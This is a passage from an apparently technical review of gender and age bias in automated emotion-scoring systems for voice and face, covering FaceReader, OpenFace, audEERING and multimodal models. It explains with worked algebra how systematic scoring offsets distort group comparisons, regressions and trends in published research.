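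Derington and colleagues included the pitch tests because a model might use high pitch as a shortcut for high arousal. They sorted speakers by average pitch into groups up to 145 Hz, from 145 to 190 Hz, and above 190 Hz. These groups largely coincide with gender. To distinguish the effect of pitch from that of gender, an auditor could plot each speaker's average signed error against their usual pitch, separately for women and men. If the error rises with pitch among both women and men, the model is probably using the shortcut. In the example with equal numbers of women and men, the error would rise by about 0.011 per semitone. If there is a gender gap but no such rise, the cause is more likely to be resonance, the labels or another difference between women and men.

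### What audEERING reports about its own model

audEERING reports that, for the model in its current product, accuracy for each gender is within 0.06 of accuracy on the whole test set, and recall and precision are within 0.1. The difference in accuracy between women and men could be about twice as large. The company says it checks whether the model predicts some range of values too often for one group, but it doesn't give the direction of any gender difference. It does report that average scores differ by up to 4% across languages.

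These are a company's figures for a product it sells. The product's arousal scores run from −1 to 1, so a gap of 0.06 is equivalent to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the researchers behind the two larger studies of arousal scores, by Wagner and colleagues and Derington and colleagues, also worked at audEERING. Gorrostieta and colleagues worked at Cogito, which was interested in analysing call-centre recordings. A customer who needs to compare women with men would need the signed gap on recordings like their own.

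### Differences in recognising emotion categories

Most other speech audits test whether a model names the right emotion. The largest is *Emo-bias*, for which Lin and colleagues trained 96 models, one for each pairing of 16 speech representations with six English and Mandarin datasets. They compared F1 scores, which combine recall and precision, for women and men. Most models did slightly better for women overall, but the differences for single emotions were much larger, and some favored women while others favored men. On a Mandarin podcast dataset, F1 was about 29 points higher for women on happiness and about 25 points higher for men on neutral speech. On MSP-Podcast, the largest advantage for women was on anger, at 8 to 10 points in most models.

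The pattern of gender bias depended more on the dataset than on how speech was represented. In the acted datasets, women's advantage tended to be largest for the emotions that were more common in women's clips than in men's (correlations of 0.35 to 1.00). The correlations were weaker in the two podcast datasets. Lin and colleagues conclude that the mix of emotions in the training data strongly affects gender bias.

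Part of that relationship may come from how F1 is calculated, because F1 is higher for more common emotions even when a model's error rates stay the same. Suppose a model detects 70% of happy clips and wrongly labels 10% of the others as happy, for both women and men. If 40% of the women's clips and 20% of the men's are happy, F1 is 0.76 for women and 0.67 for men. For datasets tested by cross-validation, Lin and colleagues calculated the mix of emotions from all the clips, including those used for testing, so this effect could contribute to their correlations.

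*Emo-bias* can't show whether women's emotions get higher intensity scores. A model may identify happy women more reliably because it uses the label "happy" more freely for women, or because it both misses fewer happy women and mislabels fewer other women as happy. Even if a model overuses a label for women, we can't infer from this whether a model that rates arousal scores women too high.

Gender differences in accuracy can also depend on who labelled the recordings. Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues collected 999 voice messages that 100 Spanish speakers had sent to people they knew, and trained models to sort them into low, neutral and high arousal. Accuracy was about 10 points higher for men when clinical psychologists supplied the labels, but 1.9 points higher for women when three non-experts did. Neither difference is reliable, because the test set had only 20 speakers and the raters often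 disagreed about arousal. Still, the reversal is a good reason to repeat an audit with labels from a second panel before attributing a gender difference to the model.

More recent studies also concentrate on categories. *Is It Still Fair?* (2025) examines whether gender fairness carries over from one podcast dataset to another. *Multiclass Fairness Analysis of Qwen2-Audio in Speech Emotion Recognition* (D'Asaro, Márquez Villacís and colleagues, 2026) examines an audio language model. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* includes an example of a fairness evaluation for speech emotion recognition, which likewise uses F1, overall accuracy, and rates of correct and false detections. False detections help to reveal a shift. If a model detects more of women's anger but also detects it more often in women who aren't angry, it is probably biased towards labelling women as angry.

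### Age

Women's pitch usually falls after menopause as the vocal folds thicken, while men's often rises in old age as the folds become thinner and stiffer. A model that relies on pitch would therefore tend to score older women lower than younger women, and older men higher than younger men.

An audit that pools women and men could miss this age bias completely. In the pitch-only example with balanced training data, if pitch fell by two semitones with age in women and rose by two semitones in men, older women's scores would be 0.022 lower than younger women's, and older men's would be 0.022 higher than younger men's. The average age bias would be zero, but the gender gap would shrink from 0.11 among younger speakers to 0.07 among older ones.

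Other changes with age are more similar in women and men. Older people tend to speak more slowly, which a model may score as calm. Their voices are often rougher or less steady, which could resemble the strain of strong emotion. Children have short vocal tracts and high voices, often above 250 Hz, so a model trained on adults may score them as excited. audEERING's software has a separate category for children's voices because they differ so much from adults' voices.

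None of the gender audits above compares age groups. Wagner and colleagues limited their fairness analysis to gender because they didn't have enough data on other attributes. audEERING acknowledges that expression may vary with age, and its software estimates a speaker's age, but its fairness tests cover only accent, language, pitch and sex.

Borre and colleagues call age bias particularly under-examined. They tested Wagner and colleagues' model with recordings of 12 Danish teenagers and 12 adults aged 55 to 82. Each participant said "It is time to get ready" in English and in Danish, trying to sound happy, sad, angry and calm. The researchers had chosen a target point for valence and arousal for each emotion, and they measured how far the model's scores were from it. They found no significant difference between the age groups for any emotion in either language.

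This result is weak evidence about age bias in scores. Distance has no direction, so it can't show whether either group's scores were too high or too low. There were also no human ratings, so a miss could have come from the model or from the acting. The groups were small too. For anger in English, the average distance was 0.590 for the adults and 0.504 for the teenagers, on scales from −1 to 1. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.08 to 0.25, so the data don't rule out a large age effect. The system logged every valence and arousal score, so the same recordings could show whether one group's scores were higher. With human ratings, they could also show whether that difference was an error.

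Recording conditions can create a false age difference, for example if older participants take part by telephone and younger ones use a headset. When audEERING simulated a poor telephone line, 14% of its model's arousal scores changed noticeably. Health may also matter, because when Derington and colleagues added a single cough to clips that one model had classified as neutral, the model reclassified 37% of them as happy. Auditors testing for age bias should therefore record everyone with the same equipment and check clips for coughs and background noise.

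Licht found that five multimodal models scored older politicians lower than the raters did, which is more direct evidence of an age shift, but those models also received video. CREMA-D is a good starting point for testing the voice alone, because its 91 actors were aged 20 to 74 and one set of its ratings is based only on the sound. The Spanish voice messages come from natural conversations and include 25 speakers in each of four age bands, but no speaker is over 55.

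## Scores computed from the face

Some permanent features of a face resemble expressions, just as a naturally high voice resembles an excited one. A lowered brow is part of the standard angry expression, but many people have low brows at rest. If software counts the resting position as a movement, these people's anger scores will be too high in every frame.

### How the software gets from a face to a score

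FaceReader, one of the two programs that Li and colleagues tested, comes from the Dutch company Noldus. According to Noldus' *7 things you need to know about FaceReader*, the program finds the face in the image, builds a model of it from 468 landmarks, and passes the model to a neural network trained on 100,000 images. The network returns scores for six emotions, contempt and a neutral state.

Landmarks give the positions of the brows, eyelids and lips. Other signs of movement appear mainly in the skin, such as the furrows between the brows in a frown or the folds beside the mouth in a smile, and software can detect these only from the pixels. *Everyday Beliefs About Emotion Perceptually Derived From Neutral Facial Appearance* (Albohn and Adams, 2020) used a version of FaceReader that drew on both landmarks and pixels. OpenFace, a free toolkit, reports movements instead of emotions. It detects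 18 action units and can also score their strength.

According to Noldus' *FaceReader technical specifications*, each emotion score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both the intensity and the clarity of the emotion. An older man may smile as broadly as a young one, but folds around his mouth can make the smile less distinct. If that lowers his score, the software understates his happiness when he smiles. The same folds may raise his scores for negative emotions when his face is at rest. An auditor therefore can't assume that an age difference in scores measured on neutral faces also holds for expressive ones.

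### Permanent features that resemble expressions

Eyelids and the corners of the mouth droop with age, which can look like sadness, and wrinkles and folds can look like the creases of an expression. Men's resting faces resemble anger more than women's do, because men tend to have lower brows, thinner lips and squarer jaws. *What Facial Appearance Reveals Over Time* (Adams, Garrido and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier experiment with a network that had learned to detect emotions from facial measurements alone. The network scored men's neutral faces as angrier and less happy than women's neutral faces.

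Beards can hide the chin and the edges of the lips, but there is little evidence on their effect. In *Female, white, 27?*, Pahl, Rieger and colleagues (2022) tested how well OpenFace and a research model called NISL2020 detect action units. Both detected raised lip corners almost as well in men with beards as in men without (F1 of 0.46 against 0.48 for OpenFace, and 0.69 against 0.70 for NISL2020). The comparison included no other movement near the mouth, so it doesn't show how beards affect scores for the chin or for pressed lips.

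Glasses had a larger effect. OpenFace's F1 for raised cheeks was 0.49 for people without glasses and 0.31 for people with them, and NISL2020's F1 for lowered brows was 0.31 without glasses and 0.09 with them. Only about 20 people in each test wore glasses. Still, older people wear glasses more often, so an auditor who doesn't record them may mistake their effect for an effect of age. Make-up might also shift scores, for example by darkening the brows or changing the outline of the lips. An auditor can check this by comparing scores for photographs of the same neutral faces with and without make-up.

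Camera position can also make a face appear to show an emotion. Noldus' *Q&A FaceReader webinar* (2026) warns of a small bias towards "angry" when the camera is on top of the monitor and towards "surprised" when it is below, because people tend to tilt their heads when they show these emotions. If everyone uses the same chair and camera, shorter people are filmed from a higher angle. Women are shorter on average, so this could make their anger scores slightly too high even if the software treats women's and men's faces alike.

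### What calibration does

FaceReader can adjust a person's scores for the way their face looks at rest. Noldus' *Continuous Calibration* gives the formula for every expression except neutral:

$$I' = \frac{\max(0,\ I - c)}{1 - c}$$

$I$ is the original score and $c$ is the person's score for the same expression in a calibration image. Noldus' *FaceReader methodology note* gives the example of someone who scored 0.3 for anger in their most neutral image. After calibration, this person's score of 0.3 becomes 0, 0.65 becomes 0.5, and 1 stays at 1.

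The formula is exact if the influence of the resting face fades as the expression gets stronger. If low brows instead add 0.3 to every score, the calibrated score is too high. A true anger level of 0.5 would produce a score of 0.8, which calibration would turn into 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71. With a smaller offset of $c$ = 0.05, the same true level would come out as 0.53.

The result also depends on the calibration image. FaceReader analyses two seconds of video and uses the frame that its face model fits best, which may not be the most neutral one. If someone frowns throughout those two seconds, the program will subtract the frown from the rest of the recording.

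Noldus' *Participant Calibration* recommends calibration only for people who visibly look angry or sad by nature, because it may reduce accuracy for others. Following this advice is risky when comparing age groups, because a researcher may calibrate more older people than young people, and the two groups' scores would then be computed differently.

Noldus' *Additional Options* describes a second method, which replaces the calibration image with the person's average score over all earlier frames. It suits a study of brief reactions, but it removes the effect of lasting expressions as well as lasting facial features. A woman who smiles steadily at 0.6 and a man who doesn't smile at all would both get happiness scores of about zero.

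### The age offset in neutral faces

Neutral photographs are a simple way to test for an offset between groups. If nobody in them is expressing anything, the true level is the same for everyone, so any difference between the groups' average scores is an error. The auditor doesn't need human ratings, which can be biased because raters tend to read emotion into older faces too.

Albohn and Adams ran this test with 888 neutral photographs of older and younger adults from three collections. FaceReader 6.1 could analyse 878 of them. Its valence score, which runs from −1 to +1, averaged −0.051 for the older faces and 0.000 for the younger ones, a difference that would be about 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the clearest evidence of an age offset in the size of face scores.

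The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small compared with the variation between individual faces. Age explains only about 2% of the variance in valence. The reported test statistic implies a standard deviation of about 0.19 within each age group, so older faces scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on average. The 95% interval for the difference is about 0.02 to 0.08.

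The offset can distort a comparison of averages even if it explains only a small share of the variance. Suppose older viewers enjoy a film slightly more than younger ones, with a true valence 0.05 higher. If the offset is the same for expressive faces, FaceReader 6.1 would show no difference. If older viewers' true valence were 0.50 higher, the same offset would hardly matter.

The valence score doesn't show which emotion caused the offset. Older faces resembled anger less than young ones in the shape measurements, so anger is an unlikely cause if the software relied on shape alone. But the software also analysed the pixels, so wrinkles may have raised the anger score, or drooping features may have raised the sadness score. An audit should report each emotion separately.

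### Traces of habitual expression

A person's neutral face may carry marks of the expressions they have made most often. If so, the software could be detecting something real. Adams and colleagues tested this idea with human raters. They took photographs from videos of 30 people aged 65 to 94 and 30 aged 20 to 30 talking about neutral topics such as breakfast. An expert in facial coding picked the frames that best showed each person's resting face. The people photographed had filled in a questionnaire about their positive and negative feelings, and students rated how positive or negative their faces looked.

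For the 15 older women, the ratings correlated at about 0.6 with the positive feelings they had reported, in each of three studies. The correlation was only 0.15 to 0.20 for the older men and close to zero for the young people. The ratings did not predict negative feelings in any group.

These results are uncertain. With 15 women, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.59 runs from about 0.11 to 0.85, and the difference between older women and older men could easily be due to chance. The three studies used different raters but the same 60 photographs, so they don't show that the finding would hold for other faces.

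Habitual smiling may make some older women's faces look more cheerful than others, but it can't explain why older faces look more negative than young ones on average. The older and younger people reported similar feelings, yet in the first study students rated the older faces 11 points more negative on a 100-point scale. And if a score is supposed to measure what someone is expressing now, any effect of past smiling is an error anyway.

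### The separate model for older faces

Adams and colleagues also ran their photographs through FaceReader 6.1. They used its general model for the young faces and its "elderly" model, designed to allow for wrinkles and sagging, for the older ones. They found no significant effect of age.

The special model may have removed the offset, but 60 faces were too few to tell. The average "neutral" score was 0.78 for the older faces and 0.85 for the younger ones, a difference with a 95% interval of about −0.07 to 0.20. Reliably detecting a valence gap of 0.051 would take about 215 faces in each age group.

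Noldus has since dropped the elderly model. According to Noldus' *What Is New in FaceReader 10*, the current version finds and models faces with a new technique, and offers only a general model, an East Asian model and one for babies. The age offset in version 6.1, like the results for versions 7 and 8 below, is therefore a reason to test version 10, but not an estimate of its bias.

### Errors in detecting movements

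Most other audits of age bias count right and wrong answers, so they give only indirect evidence about the size of scores. For *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain* (2022), Lautenbacher, Hassan and colleagues filmed 20 people aged 20 to 39 and 20 aged 40 to 65 while a device applied painful heat to their lower leg. They compared the action units that FaceReader 7 detected in 400 five-second clips with those that trained coders had found.

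On average across 20 action units, FaceReader found 36% of the movements that the coders had recorded (recall), and 43% of its detections were correct (precision). Precision was significantly lower for the older group, while recall and F1 did not differ significantly. If recall was in fact equal, the software produced more false detections per real movement in older faces. This would happen if it detected lines and folds as expressions.

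Two action units fit this explanation. FaceReader under-reported most movements, but it reported lowered lip corners 69 times, compared with the coders' 33, and closed eyes 136 times, compared with their 56. Drooping mouth corners and eyelids could cause these errors. However, the published counts combine the two age groups, and the older group's average age was only 52, so the link to ageing is a guess. The coders also rated the strength of each movement on a five-point scale, which the study didn't use but which would allow a proper audit of the intensity scores.

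Pahl and colleagues covered a wider range of ages. They estimated the age and gender of people in ten sets of recordings and found that 71% of the frames showed someone between 20 and 30. Both programs they tested did worse on older faces.

| Age | OpenFace, F1 (people) | NISL2020, F1 (people) |
|---|---|---|
| 15–24 | 0.37 (96) | 0.62 (166) |
| 25–34 | 0.38 (34) | 0.60 (219) |
| 35–44 | 0.31 (4) | 0.57 (23) |
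| 45–54 | 0.30 (2) | 0.30 (9) |
| 55–64 | 0.14 (1) | 0.22 (9) |
| 65–74 | 0.06 (1) | 0.36 (5) |

The OpenFace results for people over 55 come from one person in each age group, so they can't support any conclusion about age. The evidence for NISL2020's decline is somewhat better, but part of the decline may reflect image quality. Many of the older people come from a single dataset of patients with shoulder pain, and its images are of poor quality. NISL2020's F1 for that whole dataset was only 0.27.

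The gender differences were smaller and went in opposite directions. OpenFace did better on men (0.40 against 0.35) and NISL2020 on women (0.61 against 0.55). Pahl and colleagues used OpenFace's yes-or-no output, not its intensity scores, so these figures don't show how large any offset in those scores is.

### Errors in naming emotions

Kim, Bryant and colleagues, in *Age Bias in Emotion Detection*, tested four commercial services: Amazon Rekognition, Face++, Microsoft Face and Sighthound. They used photographs from FACES, a collection in which 171 adults pose five emotions and a neutral face. The services return a confidence for each emotion, and the researchers took the emotion with the highest confidence as the answer.

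All four services were most accurate for people aged 19 to 31 and least accurate for those aged 69 to 80. None exceeded 68% mean accuracy for the oldest group, although human judges had identified the emotions in the photographs with at least 95% accuracy. Gender did not explain the age difference.

This is strong evidence that the services misread older faces more often, but it covers only classification. The results are also old, since Kim and colleagues ran the tests in 2019 and repeated them on updated algorithms in 2020. Microsoft has since withdrawn emotion recognition from its service.

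### Mothers and fathers at home

Laboratory photographs are much easier to analyse than everyday video. Burgess, Culpin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the efficacy of an automated facial coding software*, applied FaceReader 8 to recordings that 13 fathers and 14 mothers made with head-mounted cameras while feeding or playing with their babies. When a human coder could see the parent's face, the software detected it only about 25% of the time, for both mothers and fathers.

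For the remaining frames, the researchers used FaceReader's scores to predict which of four categories the coder had chosen.

| Expression | Accuracy, fathers | Accuracy, mothers |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 74% | 74% |
| Neutral | 70% | 66% |
| Negative | 58% | 53% |
| Surprise | 84% | 73% |

With so few parents, the 95% intervals for fathers and mothers overlap in every category. The study therefore doesn't establish a gender difference in agreement with the coders.

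Burgess and colleagues also report average scores, which could reveal an offset. Happiness averaged 0.85 for mothers and 0.56 for fathers, even though the coders saw positive expressions about equally often in both (28% of the mothers' frames and 31% of the fathers'). This appears to be a large bias.

The gap in average happiness scores between mothers (0.85) and fathers (0.56) is probably a scaling error. The researchers state that they rescaled the eight expression scores to add up to 1, but the published averages add up to 1.47 for mothers and 0.97 for fathers. Dividing each happiness average by its total gives 0.58 for both. Only the original scores could confirm this, so the gap shouldn't count as evidence of a gender offset.

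### Rankings that depend on the measure of bias

Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor (2025), in *Faces of Fairness*, trained or fine-tuned seven image models on four large collections of face photographs and compared their errors across groups. Two of their measures are especially relevant here. Equal opportunity compares recall, and treatment equality compares the ratio of missed cases to false detections. The table gives the differences between women and men, averaged over seven expressions, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 100.

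| Model | Equal opportunity | Treatment equality |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 4.3 | 9.6 |
| MobileNet | 5.1 | 10.2 |
| XceptionNet | 5.4 | 7.8 |
| POSTER | 6.7 | 11.6 |
| CEPrompt | 6.7 | 13.5 |
| ViT | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| CLIP | 7.5 | 8.6 |

CLIP, a model that links images with text, has the largest gender difference on equal opportunity and the second smallest on treatment equality. When Hosseini and colleagues also included age and race, CLIP was still among the worst on equal opportunity and among the best on treatment equality. So a vendor could present the same model as one of the fairest or one of the least fair, depending on the measure it chose.

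For an audit of scores, treatment equality is the more informative of the two. If a model labels women "happy" too readily, it misses few happy women and wrongly labels many other women happy, so its ratio of misses to false detections is lower for women than for men. But Hosseini and colleagues report only the size of the difference, so their results don't show which group the model favours. All the results concern classification.

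A third measure, demographic parity, applies statistical parity to labels. The shares of women and men labelled "happy" differed by 14 to 16 percentage points in every model. The gap was slightly larger, at 18 points, in the photograph collections' own labels, which mark about 53% of the women and 35% of the men as happy. The models may therefore simply have reproduced the gap in those labels. The labels themselves may be unfair, since Chen and Joo found gender bias in labels of this kind.

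Pahl and colleagues found age to be the strongest source of bias, but *Faces of Fairness*, by Hosseini and colleagues, found less bias by age than by gender or race. This is probably because only about 1% of its photographs show people over 54, and 98% show people whom the program DeepFace judged to be between 16 and 53. Its low figures for age bias mostly compare young adults with middle-aged ones, so they don't show that bias is low for people in their seventies.

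### Testing a current version

An auditor can repeat the neutral-face test on any current program that returns continuous scores. The main obstacle is getting faces from enough people. If FACES has about 57 people in each of its three age groups and scores vary as much as in FaceReader 6.1, the test could reliably detect no valence gap smaller than about 0.10, which is twice the gap that Albohn and Adams found. They had to combine three collections to get enough faces.

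The photographs must also come from outside the software's training data. OpenFace's developers trained it on the shoulder-pain recordings, one of the few action-unit datasets with many people over 35, so its errors on those recordings would probably be smaller than on older faces it was not trained on.

The auditor should run the test with calibration switched off, then add expressive faces in which trained coders have rated the strength of each movement. Noldus' *How Does FaceReader Work?* advises using one version of FaceReader throughout a project, because version 10 uses different methods from earlier ones. If a study scored younger participants with version 9 and older ones with version 10, the update alone could produce an age difference in the scores.

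## How biased scores distort comparisons between groups

A study that compares women's and men's average scores adds the system's gender bias to its result. Each group's average score equals its average reference score plus its mean prediction error, so subtracting the men's average from the women's gives

$$\bar{s}_w - \bar{s}_m = (\bar{y}_w - \bar{y}_m) + (\text{MPE}_w - \text{MPE}_m)$$

where $\bar{s}$ is a group's average score and $\bar{y}$ its average reference score. If the reference is unbiased, the first bracket is the true difference. The second is the gap in mean error. With a gap of +0.031, a true difference of zero becomes 0.031. If men are really 0.031 more aroused, the study finds no difference, and if they are really 0.020 more aroused, it finds that women are more aroused by 0.011. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns, errors that depend on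 a variable in the analysis can exaggerate or reverse a relationship as well as weaken it.

Regressing the scores on gender gives the same result, because the coefficient of a two-valued variable is a difference between averages. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) derives the change in the coefficient as the covariance between group and error, divided by the variance of group. If women make up a share $p$ of the sample and the gap in average error between women and men is $G$, the covariance is $p(1-p)G$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the coefficient shifts by $G$ whatever the share of women. This holds even when the average error over the whole sample is zero, as in the paper's example.

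### Larger samples and false differences

Suppose women and men are equally aroused, but their average scores differ by 0.031. If scores within each gender have a standard deviation of 0.123, about the spread of the human ratings in Licht's parliamentary data, the false difference is 0.031 / 0.123, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. The table shows what a study would typically find if every speech came from a different person.

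| Speeches per gender | Standard error | Typical 95% interval | Chance of a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.025 | −0.017 to 0.079 | 24% |
| 200 | 0.012 | 0.007 to 0.055 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.020 to 0.042 | over 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.028 to 0.034 | practically 100% |

With an unbiased system, the last column would be 5% in every row. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, but the gap stays the same size, so the largest study gives the strongest statistical support for the wrong answer. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also warns that systematic error can make conclusions misleading even in large samples. Automated scoring makes this problem more common because it lets researchers analyse tens of thousands of recordings, which they could never afford to have people rate.

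### Gender and age in the Canadian parliament

The regressions in Licht's revised study show how much the choice of scorer can matter. The table gives coefficients on the nine-point scale, with standard errors in brackets. Licht reports the coefficient for men, so the table reverses the signs in the gender column.

| Scorer | Women minus men | Ages 55–79 minus 24–44 | Opposition minus government |
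|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | −0.066 (0.111) | −0.341 (0.130) | 1.053 (0.280) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.244 (0.167) | −0.780 (0.196) | 1.046 (0.423) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.243 (0.147) | −0.535 (0.172) | 0.949 (0.372) |
| Qwen 3 Omni Thinking | +0.169 (0.121) | −0.470 (0.142) | 0.651 (0.306) |
| Qwen 3 Omni Instruct | +0.136 (0.117) | −0.525 (0.137) | 0.698 (0.296) |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B | −0.368 (0.108) | −0.495 (0.126) | 0.230 (0.272) |

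The human ratings show no clear gender difference in arousal, with a 95% interval from about −0.28 to 0.15. Four models rate women higher, though none of these differences is individually significant. Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B rates men higher (t = 3.4). A researcher who used only Qwen would report that men speak with more arousal than women (p < 0.001), while one who used Gemini would see a tendency in the opposite direction. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes choosing a model as choosing a particular pattern of errors, which makes findings harder to replicate.

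Sampling error is unlikely to explain the disagreement between the models. The gender coefficients of Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B differ by 0.612 points. The standard error of that difference would be about 0.20 if the two models' scores were uncorrelated, and smaller if they were positively correlated.

The age result is different because the oldest group is calmer than the youngest in all six regressions. A study that needed only the direction of the difference would reach the same conclusion with any of the models. But the models' estimates of the difference are 1.4 to 2.3 times the human estimate, so a study that used them would overstate how much calmer older politicians are.

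These standard errors don't account for repeated speeches by the same politician. If the scores of two such speeches had a correlation of 0.5, Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B's gender difference would stop being significant at about five speeches per politician, and the age difference in the human ratings at fewer than three. The 0.5 is a guess, but politicians differ in temperament, so the true correlation could easily be higher than the 0.15 estimated for the errors in the actors' scores.

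### When a comparison survives

Most of the models estimate the difference between opposition and government speakers much more accurately. Both Gemini models are within 10% of the human estimate, and the two Qwen 3 models' estimates are about two thirds as large. All four estimated differences are statistically significant. The exception is Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B, whose estimate is about a fifth as large as the human one.

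A gender offset affects this comparison only if the two sides have different shares of women. If those shares are $p_A$ and $p_B$, then

$$\text{false difference} = (p_A - p_B)\,G$$

Suppose 45% of opposition speakers and 30% of government speakers are women. With a gender gap of 0.031, the false difference between the two sides is 0.15 × 0.031 = 0.005, or 0.04 points on the nine-point scale. That is less than 4% of the difference the human raters found, but it could matter in a study of a much smaller effect. If there were no true difference, the false one would have an even chance of being statistically significant with about 5,400 speeches on each side.

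Age differences between the groups add to this distortion. Gemini 3 Flash has a gender gap of 0.039 in the regressions and scores speakers over 44 about 0.055 too low relative to younger ones. If 70% of the opposition and 80% of the government are over 44, age adds 0.0055 to the gap between the two groups' scores and gender adds 0.0059. Together they make the opposition look 0.09 points more aroused than the government on the nine-point scale.

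Including gender and age in the regression removes these false differences, provided that the system's gender and age biases are the same in both groups being compared. The regression in effect compares women with women and older speakers with older speakers. The gender and age coefficients then include the bias, so a study can adjust for gender to compare the two groups but can't interpret the gender coefficient as a difference in expression.

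Adjustment doesn't help if the speaker's political side itself biases the scores. Opposition members spend question time criticising the government, and a model that processes their words may score criticism as arousal even when the delivery is calm. Removing this bias requires human ratings for part of the sample. Design-based supervised learning, one of the methods that *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reviews, uses such ratings.

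Compressing the scale can hide part of a model's offset when the two work in opposite directions. In Licht's data, most models' scores understate the difference between the sides, possibly because they compress the scale. If compression is the whole reason, Qwen 3 Omni Thinking shrinks real differences to 62% of their size. The human age difference of −0.341 would then shrink to −0.211, but the model's scores show −0.470. On that assumption, the model's age offset is about −0.26 points, twice the −0.13 that comes from subtracting the human coefficient from the model's.

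The human result that the models are supposed to reproduce also depends on which variables the regression includes. In the first version of the study, Licht regressed arousal on the speaker's side alone and found no significant difference between sides in the human ratings. In the revision, he added party, gender and age, and the difference became 1.053 points. Given the number of speeches, the standard error of the first estimate was probably 0.11 to 0.13, so the estimate must have been below about 0.25.

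Gender and age can't explain a jump that large. Even if one side were all young men and the other all older women, the human coefficients would account for only 0.4 points. Most of the change must come from party. With party in the regression, the estimate compares a party in opposition with the same party in government, so it comes from parties that sat on both sides at different times. The first version included a warning that the models could mislead later analyses. In the revision, most of them support a similar conclusion about the two sides. Licht presents this as one illustration, and a model that passes this test could fail with different variables.

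### Interactions

Researchers sometimes test whether a situation affects women and men differently, for example whether being in opposition raises women's arousal more than men's. A constant gender offset in the scores does not bias this comparison, because it cancels when the researcher subtracts each gender's average in government from its average in opposition. The researcher then compares the two differences.

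An error that grows with intensity does not cancel when changes in scores are compared between groups. Suppose opposition raises true arousal by 0.13 for everyone, but a system's scores rise by 0.9 per unit of true arousal for women and only 0.6 for men. Scores then rise by 0.117 for women and 0.078 for men, so opposition appears to affect women 50% more. Even a constant offset can create a false interaction if a study uses a cut-off to sort scores into "high" and "low".

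### Scores used as predictors

Researchers also use scores to predict something else, such as how voters respond to a speaker. Let $Y$ be the voters' rating, $a$ the speaker's true arousal and $W$ a variable that is 1 for women and 0 for men. Leaving out random error, suppose that

$$Y = \alpha + \beta a + \theta W$$

The researcher has the score $s$ instead of $a$. For men it is too high by a constant $o_m$, and for women by $o_m + G$. Replacing $a$ with $s - o_m - GW$ gives

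$$Y = (\alpha - \beta o_m) + \beta s + (\theta - \beta G)W$$

The slope $\beta$ is still correct, but the gender coefficient is wrong by $-\beta G$. Suppose ratings rise by 2 points as arousal goes from 0 to 1, and voters treat equally aroused women and men alike. With a gap $G$ of 0.031, voters would appear to rate women 0.062 points lower than men with the same arousal score. Researchers would then mistake the software's bias for a small prejudice among voters.

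If the regression leaves out gender, the scoring error biases the slope. Suppose voters really do rate women 0.5 points higher than equally aroused men. If the sample has equal numbers of women and men, and true arousal has the same average for both and a standard deviation of 0.123, the estimated slope will be 2.22 instead of 2. Because women tend to get higher arousal scores, the regression attributes part of the voters' preference for women to arousal. An error that is the same for everybody doesn't change the slope. In a simulation in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, adding systematic error to the predictor left the slope essentially unchanged, at 0.49.

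### Trends over time

A gender offset can create a false trend if the share of women changes. If women's share of speeches rises from 20% to 40% over two decades, an offset of 0.031 raises the average score by 0.2 × 0.031 = 0.006. The chamber then seems slightly more emotional, even if neither women nor men speak more emotionally than before. Calculating separate trends for women and men avoids this problem.

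Changing the scoring model partway through a series can cause a larger error. In Licht's parliamentary test set, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored speakers 0.049 too low on average and Qwen 3 Omni Thinking scored them 0.025 too high. Switching from Gemini to Qwen would raise the average by 0.074, twelve times the false trend from the changing share of women. Researchers who extend an old series should rescore all of it with the same model version.

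Following the same people for years removes any bias that stays constant for each person, but not bias that changes with age. If Gemini 3 Flash's scores for a politician fall by 0.054 after their mid-forties, as its age gap suggests, the politician will seem to have grown calmer with experience. But that gap comes from comparing different people, so it may not reflect how scores change as one person ages.

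### Anger in German election debates

The same algebra can show how fragile a published finding is. *Gender, Candidate Emotional Expression, and Voter Reactions During Televised Debates* (Boussalis, Coan and colleagues, 2021) compared Angela Merkel with the four men she debated between 2005 and 2017, and the women with the men in a 2017 debate between smaller parties. Microsoft's Face API gave each face a confidence from 0 to 1 for each of eight emotions. The researchers averaged these confidences for each second, then estimated the differences, controlling for topic type.

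| Debate | Anger, women minus men | Happiness, women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| 2005, Merkel and Schröder | −0.003 | +0.037 |
| 2009, Merkel and Steinmeier | −0.015 | −0.016 |
| 2013, Merkel and Steinbrück | −0.029 | +0.026 |
| 2017, Merkel and Schulz | −0.007 | +0.017 |
| 2017, two women and three men | −0.006 | +0.018 |

Boussalis and colleagues conclude that the women expressed less anger, and all five anger differences are highly significant. An offset in the scores would remove a difference of the same size. The offset needed is three thousandths of the scale in 2005 and less than three hundredths even in 2013. For happiness, the only significant difference is in 2005, and an offset of 0.007 would make it non-significant.

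An additive offset isn't the most natural model for scores this close to zero, since confidences can't be negative. The men's average anger scores ranged only from about 0.005 to 0.03. If Merkel had been as angry as Steinbrück in 2013, the software would have had to miss almost all of her anger, which seems unlikely. But it could also have scored Steinbrück's resting face as slightly angry. An average of 0.03 from low brows or thin lips would be enough, and men's resting faces resemble anger more than women's.

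The statistical significance doesn't rule this out. It comes from thousands of seconds of video (5,117 in 2013), so it shows that the software reliably scored these two faces differently. The five debates include only three women and seven men. Merkel scored lower than all four opponents, which is better evidence than any individual p-value, but a peculiarity of her face would affect all four comparisons.

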